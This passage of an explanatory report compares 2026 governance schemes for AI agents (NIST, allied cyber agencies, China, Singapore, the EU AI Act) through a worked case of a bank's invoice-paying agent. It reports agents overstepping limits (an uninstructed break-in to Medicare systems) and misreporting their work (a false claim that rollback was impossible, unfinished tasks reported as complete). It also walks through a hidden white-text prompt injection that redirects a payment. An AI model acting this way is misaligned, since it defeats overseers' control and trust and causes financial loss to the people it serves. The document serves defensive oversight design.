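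The hotel chain might therefore have more freedom to automate rejections at a hotel in London than at one in Madrid, although British discrimination law would still apply. The AI Act does not govern a purely British hiring process, but it could apply if managers in London used the agent to choose staff for Madrid.

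## The United States, allied security agencies and China

The EU's AI Act is binding but contains no rules specifically for agents. In 2026 the United States, a group of allied cyber agencies and China all published documents specifically about agents, but a company can ignore most of them without breaking a law. America's standards institute wants agents from different companies to identify themselves and work together securely. The cyber agencies want to limit the damage from attacks and malfunctions. China's government wants agents in almost every part of the economy, with stricter control where the risks are greatest.

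### NIST and agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards and guidance for the United States but does not regulate AI companies. In February its AI centre launched a programme covering industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on identity and security. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its contribution to the standards as "voluntary guidelines". It also names "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim, so NIST is promoting agents as well as trying to make them safer.

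NIST has published most on identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft that asks for advice, proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, one question is whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task. A stolen temporary identity is of little use once the task is over, but if an agent gets a new identity for each task, investigators must link its records before they can see that it has repeated a mistake.

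The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Two industry coalitions asked for records that separate what a person intended from what the agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). In reply to another NIST request, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for signing in online, warned that many identity systems cannot yet give answers as detailed as agents require.

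In a blog post on 27 August, NIST said it wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and access rights, tied to the identity of the person or system operating them. This would make records clearer and let a hospital, for example, cut off a faulty agent without locking out the doctor who uses it.

NIST thinks existing methods of delegating access can handle many uses of agents. IMDA makes much the same recommendation on identity, and Microsoft already sells software that follows it, so deployers don't need to wait for NIST's project. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary on NIST's post, says human approval should be reserved for rare, high-impact steps to avoid approval fatigue.

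### American guidance on agent incidents

In October NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It uses "super intelligence" where NIST's earlier documents use "AI". The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also suit deployers. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Reporting includes working with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public.

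These practices address the kind of testing that led to the Medicare breach. The three agencies define a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action.

The Medicare breach fits this definition, since OpenAI had asked only for research and presumably had at least an implicit policy against breaking into government systems. The false tip in Philadelphia is less clear. Anthropic had told its model to invent a task and perform it, so a company could argue that the model was following instructions. It could also argue that one form was not "significant". An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden commands falls outside the definition, and its operator would presumably treat the incident as an ordinary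 cyberattack.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practice on affected parties partly addresses this objection. But the practices are voluntary, and victims may not know about an incident until the operator contacts them. Services Australia waited 83 days for OpenAI's email, and voluntary guidance would not have allowed it to demand an earlier one.

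| NIST's work on agents in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|
| Standards initiative (February) | Under way, to produce voluntary guidelines |
| Paper on identity and authorisation (February) | Draft that proposes a project |
| Blog posts on agent identity (August and October) | Published as advice |
| Incident practices, with NSA and CISA (October) | Published as voluntary guidance |

Nobody has to comply with any of these, and NIST cannot punish a company that doesn't. A large customer could still bind a supplier to the practices by writing them into a contract.

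### The allied agencies' guidance

CISA and the NSA had already advised more caution in May, with the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest considering alternatives, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than having an agent do it. Until security practices and standards mature, they recommend putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

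They explain the danger of excessive **privileges** with a procurement agent:

1. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
2. Other agents come to rely on what the procurement agent produces.
3. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and gains the agent's privileges.
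4. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the requests.

Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program tricked into using its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The agencies recommend many controls on privileges. An organisation should keep a registry of agents and refuse any not on it. Agents should get credentials for important actions only when they need them and prove their identity again before each one. A central system should check every request, because a permission that was reasonable at start-up may no longer be. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

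The registry and identity checks would not stop the attack, because the real agent sends the harmful requests. Narrower permissions would help more. If one agent reads contracts and another prepares payments, an attacker who takes over a tool used by the first can't pay anyone unless the second trusts what the first tells it without checking. The agencies therefore recommend separate roles with strict controls on each handover.

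The agencies advise **staged deployment**, starting with limited access and increasing it as the organisation learns how the agent behaves. GovTech introduced its coding assistants similarly. The agencies also want organisations to withdraw autonomy and access after failures, which is harder once staff depend on the agent. They give no numbers for deciding when to expand, and a good record on one task, such as drafting emails, may be weak evidence that the agent can safely do the next, such as sending them.

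The agencies' advice on **monitoring** assumes that an agent's account of its actions may be false. They advise organisations to record the agent's tool calls, memory use and privilege changes as well as its answers, and to compare what it said it would do with what it did. Several independent monitors should check the agent's reports against system logs that it cannot write to. Such a check could have exposed the Replit agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible. The agencies admit that full logs are large, repetitive and hard to use, so people may still miss important entries.

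The agencies illustrate the need for **human approval** with a malicious insider who asks an agent to install a security patch on all devices and clean up the firewall logs. The insider doesn't have permission to delete logs, but the agent does, so it carries out both requests and destroys evidence. The agencies want a person to review any request to delete logs before the agent acts on it. They also want approval for other actions where a mistake could do serious damage, such as resetting systems, deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

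If applied literally, the rule on outgoing data would overwhelm a reviewer, because an agent that searches the web contacts outside sites constantly. A deployer could let the agent reach approved sites freely and ask a person only about other sites.

The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree before moderately important actions, and adding a human for the most important ones. Suppose three agents must all approve an action, and each misses 10% of bad actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one bad action in a thousand. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the rate could be close to one in ten. Organisations should therefore use different models and give them different information to make shared mistakes less likely.

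### What changes when an agent is a security risk

IMDA also covers attacks, and Singapore's cyber agency wrote its own addendum on securing agents. But the allied agencies start from security, so an organisation must be able to contain and reverse an agent's actions before it considers how much time the agent saves. Logs need protection because an attacker or a malfunctioning agent may alter them. A good record also earns an agent less trust, since an attacker who takes over the agent would gain that trust too.

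The allied agencies pay less attention to other concerns. The hotel chain's recruitment agent could be secure and still reject older applicants unfairly. The agencies recommend monitoring for bias, but their guidance does little to give the people affected notice, an explanation or a way to challenge a decision. The AI Act and data protection law deal with these better, so a deployer can't rely on the security guidance alone.

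The limit to low-risk tasks is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and describe controls for high-stakes actions that a low-risk agent should never take. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised on using agents in cyber defence, with live monitoring and a way to halt them. Defending a network is hardly a low-risk task, so at least one of the six agencies apparently doesn't treat the limit as absolute. The limit is still a sound default for an organisation that has not yet built the controls.

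No regulator enforces the guidance, and the agencies disclaim liability for losses from relying on it. In *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, Forrester nevertheless expects it to influence organisations beyond its main audience of governments and critical infrastructure. Surace, a commentator quoted by the trade site Enterprise Security Tech, wants every agent to have a human owner who signs off on its access and risks. This is more specific than the agencies' advice to define accountability and risk ownership in policies, and it gives people someone to contact in an emergency.

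### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued their Implementation Opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides an English translation and commentary. As recently as October 2025, DigiChina's *Lexicon* described Chinese regulation specific to agents as "nascent".

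The sixth of the 38 items, on user authorisation, calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may make alone. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must stay within its authorisation.

The Opinions don't assign particular actions to these groups. For a phone assistant that helps with medical care, a developer might divide them like this:

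| Kind of decision | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Only the user decides | Agreeing to an operation |
| The agent may act with authorisation | Sending medical records to a new clinic |
| The agent decides alone | Searching for free appointments |

The division is useful because it makes a company decide in advance which actions need a human checkpoint. But the final say is of little use when an action can't be undone. If the assistant sends the records without permission, the user can object, but the clinic will still have them. A developer would therefore have to put irreversible actions in the first two groups.

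The right also belongs to the user, who may not be the person affected. For example, the Opinions promote agents that help officials with administrative approvals. The user would normally be the government office, so this item would not give a permit applicant the final say.

The seventh item calls for built-in rules and "guardrails" on agents' behaviour. It also suggests using blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to trace what agents do in important settings. Like SAFR's audit log, such a record could still preserve a false entry.

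### Filing, testing and recall

The eleventh item divides agents by where people use them and how much harm they could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the relevant sector regulator are to decide which uses to permit, and to apply measures such as filing (registering a product with the authorities), testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on companies' own assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

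The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors here, but Geopolitechs expects agents for medical diagnosis, financial risk control, government approvals and the courts to face the stricter treatment. As under the AI Act, how strictly an agent is regulated depends more on its use than on the number of actions it can take, so an office agent that can delete a company's files might face only self-assessment.

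The Opinions mostly give policy direction. They assign tasks to government departments but set no fines for companies and no start date for filing. A company's duties depend on existing law and on rules and standards that regulators issue later. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, had called for faster progress on AI legislation in its 2026 work plan.

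| Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Existing rules on generative AI, content and data | Binding where they apply to an agent |
| The three kinds of decision | Policy direction |
| Filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors | Binding where a law, regulation or mandatory standard requires them |
| Planned mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security | Binding once in force |
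| Industry conventions | Voluntary promises |

The government can also act without a law on agents. PolicyCN reports that about two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the government blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. The order was binding, but it covered only the company's ownership, not what its agents may do.

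### Who is responsible in China

The Opinions call for platforms and service providers to define each side's rights and responsibilities in their rules and user agreements. They also propose voluntary credit ratings that would mark companies down for abuses such as hiding defects. Neither measure would compensate people harmed by an agent.

A Supreme People's Court opinion is more relevant to compensation. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the opinion bases liability for generative AI software on fault, so proving harm is not enough. According to the court's official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. If an assistant chooses its own steps, its provider has to take more care than if the user approves each one. This puts more responsibility on the companies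 that control the design, as Singapore's working group also favoured. But fault is still difficult to establish when several companies built the agent.

Companies have also made voluntary commitments. In July, Baidu and other internet firms signed a pact on agents and personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November, 20 organisations led by a research institute under the industry ministry launched a broader convention. The founders include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Caijing's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026) describes the convention as a way to carry out the Opinions' section on self-regulation.

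Four of the convention's eight measures cover trust systems, security, governance and users' rights. The other four concern connecting agents and spreading their use, so the convention is partly a plan to expand the industry. It is voluntary, but it may still affect what companies do, because they have reason to keep a promise that their regulator helped to arrange.

### Deploying first

Geopolitechs' commentary summarises China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". A 2025 government plan aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The Opinions list 19 areas of use, including dispatching electricity, detecting risks in credit approval and reviewing evidence for courts. The allied agencies would presumably consider many of these too risky for now. China's regulators want to start with easier uses and proceed step by step, but they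 also have to meet the adoption target.

According to the commentary, many Chinese experts think warnings about agents escaping control are overstated, because people can set hard limits on computing power, spending and permissions, or shut a system down. Such limits work, but only if someone sets them before the agent starts, which OpenAI failed to do before the Medicare breach.

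## One payment agent under each scheme

Suppose a Singaporean bank with a branch in Frankfurt lets an agent pay the bank's own suppliers, such as cleaners, printers and software companies. The agent handles 400 invoices a day, averaging $2,000 each. It opens each invoice from a shared mailbox, matches it to an order, updates the supplier's details if they have changed, and pays. It can pay invoices of up to $10,000 on its own. An employee approves the larger ones, about 20 a day.

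The agent gets one invoice in 200 wrong, which is two a day. It sometimes misreads an amount, and it may pay a bill twice when a confirmation does not arrive. King Yew C raised the risk of double payment in a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation.

The agent opens an invoice for $9,400 that seems to come from the bank's cleaning company. The order number and amount are genuine, because an attacker has broken into the cleaning company's email, but the account number is the attacker's. The attacker has also added a note in white text on the white page, where a person would not see it, telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks and that it should update the record before paying.

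If the agent obeys, it makes two tool calls, and it has permission for both. One changes the account number and the other pays $9,400. A week later the cleaning company sends its real invoice. The agent finds that the bank has already paid for that order and rejects the invoice as a duplicate.

### Before the agent goes live

IMDA recommends tracing untrusted data, which would show the bank how data from the mailbox can reach the supplier records. The bank could then stop this fraud either by barring the agent from editing account numbers or by having an employee confirm each change by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

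IMDA also recommends a human checkpoint before irreversible actions, including payments. At Hossain and colleagues' median of 23 seconds each, approving all 400 payments would take more than two and a half hours a day. It might still miss the fraud, because the reviewer would see a real supplier, a real order and an account number that matches the record the agent has just changed. If suppliers change banks three times a week, phoning them to confirm each change would take perhaps half an hour a week and is much more likely to expose the fraud.

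The allied cyber agencies would probably advise against using this agent at all. They recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and this one pays out $800,000 a day. If the bank went ahead anyway, their advice on separating roles would be useful. One agent could read invoices and pass on a few fixed fields, and another could make payments without opening the mailbox. The fields would leave out the hidden instruction but still include the false account number, so the paying agent must take the number from the bank's records instead of the invoice.

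The EU's AI Act adds little because it does not class paying suppliers as a high-risk use. The Frankfurt branch would therefore not have to keep logs or assign a trained overseer under the Act's high-risk rules. It would have those duties from December 2027 if it used an agent to judge whether people could repay a loan.

An agent register, such as ServiceNow's, would show who owns the agent and which systems it can reach. Most usefully, it would show that the same agent can both edit account numbers and make payments, two jobs that accounting departments usually give to different people. The register would not separate these jobs, so someone at the bank would have to read the finding and remove a permission.

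### When the invoice arrives

An identity check doesn't stop the payment, because the request comes from the bank's own agent. Microsoft's Entra could stop the agent from editing the supplier records, but only if an administrator had decided beforehand that it shouldn't.

A company that isn't a bank would also have to prove its agent's authority to a bank. MAS's planned protocol is meant to make this possible. According to MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, many financial institutions have yet to establish terms or channels for agents to use their services (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*).

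Stating the mandate more precisely doesn't necessarily help. A draft posted with the internet standards body IETF (2026) divides an agent's authorisation into a mandate listing permitted actions, constraints such as maximum values, and a validity period. This agent might be authorised to pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 each until the end of the quarter, and the fraudulent payment would satisfy all of those terms.

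At a gateway such as AgentCore's, a rule that checks only the amount would also let $9,400 through. A rule on sequences of actions could forbid payment to any supplier whose account number the agent has changed in the past 24 hours, the longest period AgentCore's history-based rules can cover. But many companies pay invoices 30 days after receiving them, and the rule would not block a payment made that long after the agent changed the number.

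The bank can avoid the time limit by adding a field to each supplier's record that shows whether an employee has confirmed the current account number. Any change to the number clears the field, and the agent cannot fill it in. The gateway then needs only to check each payment on its own and block it if the number is unconfirmed. A rule about single actions can therefore prevent some harms that arise from a sequence, as long as some system records the relevant fact.

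If the bank has supplied the same rule, SAFR would deny the payment or escalate it to a person. Without that rule, it would pay automatically, and the tamper-evident audit log would record the payment to the thief as authorised. The bank should also bring changes to supplier records within SAFR's scope, so that the log shows the change that misdirected the payment as well as the payment itself.

The table assumes that the agent has obeyed the hidden text.

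| Scheme | What it asks of the bank | What would block the payment | What would only record it | Who answers for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Trace untrusted data, limit permissions, add human checkpoints | No permission to edit account numbers, or a call to the supplier | Logs of tool calls | The bank, as deployer; existing law decides any claim |
| SAFR | Check each in-scope action before it runs | A control requiring a confirmed account number | The audit log | The bank; SAFR does not allocate the loss |
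| Agent register | List the agent and name an owner | Nothing by itself; a shutdown would stop later payments | Monitoring of the agent's activity | The owner, within the bank |
| Identity system | Give the agent its own identity and a sponsor | Withholding access to supplier records | Sign-in logs | The sponsor, within the bank |
| Gateway rule | Write rules for tool calls | A rule requiring a confirmed account number | The gateway's log | Not covered |
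| AI Act | No high-risk duties for this use | Nothing | No log required | Not covered |
| Allied agencies' guidance | Avoid the use, or separate roles and require approval for serious actions | Separate agents that pay only to the recorded account; human approval | Logs the agent cannot alter | The bank, through whoever it makes accountable for the risk |

### Where the schemes agree and part

Most of the schemes are built on narrow permissions, a separate identity for the agent and a record of what it does. The bank could have all three in place and still lose the $9,400, because the payment stops only if somebody has thought specifically about account numbers.

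The schemes differ in **legal force**, but not in proportion to the risk. The AI Act is binding, but almost none of it applies to this agent. The strictest advice comes from cyber agencies that cannot enforce it. MAS's Guidelines are in between, because from October 2027 the supervisor can ask how the bank manages the agent, although SAFR remains optional. Products such as gateways have no legal force, but unlike a law alone, they can stop a payment.

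The schemes also differ in **timing**. IMDA and the cyber agencies recommend setting limits beforehand and requiring approval during the work. Identity systems and gateways mostly apply decisions that people have already made. SAFR does the same but can pass doubtful cases to a person. A register is most useful before deployment and after something goes wrong.

Albu, in a commentary for the payments industry, warns of "inappropriate sequences of actions". The invoice is an example, because testing how well the model reads invoices would not reveal that the agent can redirect a payment. Most of the controls in the table examine one action at a time, and they work here only because the bank can record that the earlier step took place.

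The Singaporean schemes place **responsibility** first on the deployer. The AI Act spreads duties more widely, but its high-risk duties don't apply to this agent. None of the schemes determines who ultimately bears the $9,400 loss. The bank probably still owes the cleaning company, though it could argue that the company's hacked email made the fraud possible.

The bank might also try to recover the money from the agent's supplier. Jenkins and colleagues point out that another company in the supply chain may hold the logs needed to establish what happened. The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable without fault, but the directive compensates individuals and would not cover the bank's lost payment. The bank's claim would therefore depend mainly on its contract, which could make the supplier pay if the agent broke a limit the bank had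 set correctly, and leave the loss with the bank if the bank had set no limit.

### Oversight in advance

How much of the work of oversight can people do before the agent starts? Baum and colleagues, in their philosophical account from September 2026, argue that for agents a large part of it has to happen then. They call what people write beforehand a "normative agenda", and it has four kinds of content. For the invoice agent, the head of accounts might write:

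- **Purposes:** pay genuine suppliers the right amount on time, and put accuracy before speed.
- **Boundaries:** pay no more than $10,000, and never edit an account number.
- **Considerations:** small suppliers depend on prompt payment.
- **Escalation triggers:** stop and ask if an account number is new, or if payments to one supplier double within a month.

They mainly argue that approving actions one at a time can miss important patterns. They imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Every refusal has a good reason, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares about supervising students and would object to this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it.

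The invoice agent could do something similar by holding back every invoice with a formatting problem. Each delay would be reasonable on its own, but over a month the suppliers without accounting software, mostly small ones, would be paid late. An employee approving each delay might never notice this pattern. The head of accounts could find it by comparing payment times across suppliers, then add a rule for the next month. Baum and colleagues regard this repeated inspection and revision as essential because nobody can write a complete agenda at the outset.

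They keep approval during the work, through escalation triggers that bring a person back in on terms fixed beforehand. So the disagreement is only about whether people can identify in advance when the agent should stop.

The account also assigns moral rather than legal responsibility. Whoever sets the agenda must be ready to explain and justify it after any harm within the scope of their role, even harm that was not their fault. They are to blame only if they have neither a justification nor an excuse. A head of accounts who had never considered the familiar fraud of changed account numbers would have trouble finding either. If she had forbidden the change and the software allowed it anyway, the provider would have to answer. She and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same loss, but who pays compensation is a separate matter.

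Baum and colleagues ran no trial of their own. They rely on argument and other people's research, including a test of live agents that found 11 kinds of failure, among them agents that reported unfinished tasks as complete. Their analysis also covers only one person supervising an agent and leaves institutions for later work. In an institution such as a bank, the person who writes the payment rules may not be the one who inspects the results or has the power to change them.

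They conclude that, as well as setting limits, people must be able to express the agenda as reasons, check the agent's record against it and revise the agenda quickly. If current technology can't support this for a high-risk agent, they think the organisation should postpone using the agent.

### The reduced-supervision paradox

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a "reduced-supervision paradox". An agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but accountability then depends more on the software and procedures that replace their attention. If nobody builds checking into the system, users and outsiders have to do it afterwards, when it may be too late to change the result.

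They examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, to see how well public documents describe these replacements.

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
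| A way to undo or repair the action | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 | 28 |

The large gap is in documentation, and Shi and DiFranzo say that the systems may have controls that the documents don't mention. A paper on how agents use web browsers, for example, has no particular reason to describe a complaints procedure. The sample was also not representative, and one person did most of the coding, with no independent second coder to check the judgements. The audit supports the claim that outsiders often can't tell who could stop or repair an agent's action, but it can't establish how often nobody could do so.

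Their method is more useful to the bank than their counts. It follows one action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. For the fraudulent invoice, the trace is excellent, since the bank can see both tool calls. Validation is weak if a second AI model checks the payment against the supplier record, because both models would rely on the number the agent changed. The bank would need independent evidence, such as the phone call. Recovery depends on how quickly the bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money.

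**Contestation** means that someone affected by an action can challenge it and have it reviewed. In this case, that person is the cleaning company, which delegated nothing to the agent and sees only a message rejecting its invoice as a duplicate. The company needs a payment reference, the name of someone who can review the case, and a way to reach that person without going back through the agent. None of the limits on the agent's actions would provide this. Baum and colleagues agree that affected people should be able to demand an answer, but they leave institutions to provide the necessary standing and resources.

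Shi and DiFranzo don't recommend requiring approval for everything either. They would have a person review an action beforehand if it is consequential and hard to reverse, if uncertainty is high, or if it affects someone other than the user. The harder an action is to repair, the more independent review it should have beforehand, since an approval request is useless once the money has gone.

### The case for approval during work

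The best reason for having a person approve actions as they happen is that people can notice problems no rule covers. Suppose the bank has protected account numbers, and an attacker colludes with a real supplier to invoice the bank for a training course that never took place. An employee who knows the course was cancelled could stop a payment that the agent's rules might allow.

Unlike anticipatory oversight, this approach is based on experiments, though their results are mixed. Anthropic's paid testers let most dangerous commands through, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught most harmful requests when the prompt explained the combined consequence.

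Yan's experiment comes closest to comparing the two approaches directly. People who approved every action blocked more overreach than people who wrote rules beforehand, but the rule-writers could not revise their rules after seeing the results, the step Baum and colleagues consider essential. The experiment is therefore evidence against limits that people write once and leave alone, but it provides much less evidence about limits that an experienced accounts department revises every month.

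The bank should rely mainly on advance limits to control the invoice agent, because it can describe the agent's most serious risks beforehand. It can require confirmed account numbers and block second payments for the same invoice. Employees would approve the 20 large payments a day and phone suppliers about changed accounts. They could also check 40 randomly chosen payments each day for problems the rules missed.

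At its current error rate, the agent makes ten mistakes a week and that sample would contain about one of them, so a new kind of mistake could continue for weeks before anyone recognised a pattern. That delay is tolerable for a misread amount that a supplier will refund, but not for payments to strangers, so those need a limit before the agent starts.

A better experiment would let one group revise its limits over several rounds and have another group approve actions throughout. Shi and DiFranzo propose related studies that would vary when a checkpoint appears and what it shows, then measure how many errors people catch and how tired they get of approving. Researchers could also plant fraudulent invoices and measure the money lost and the hours spent.
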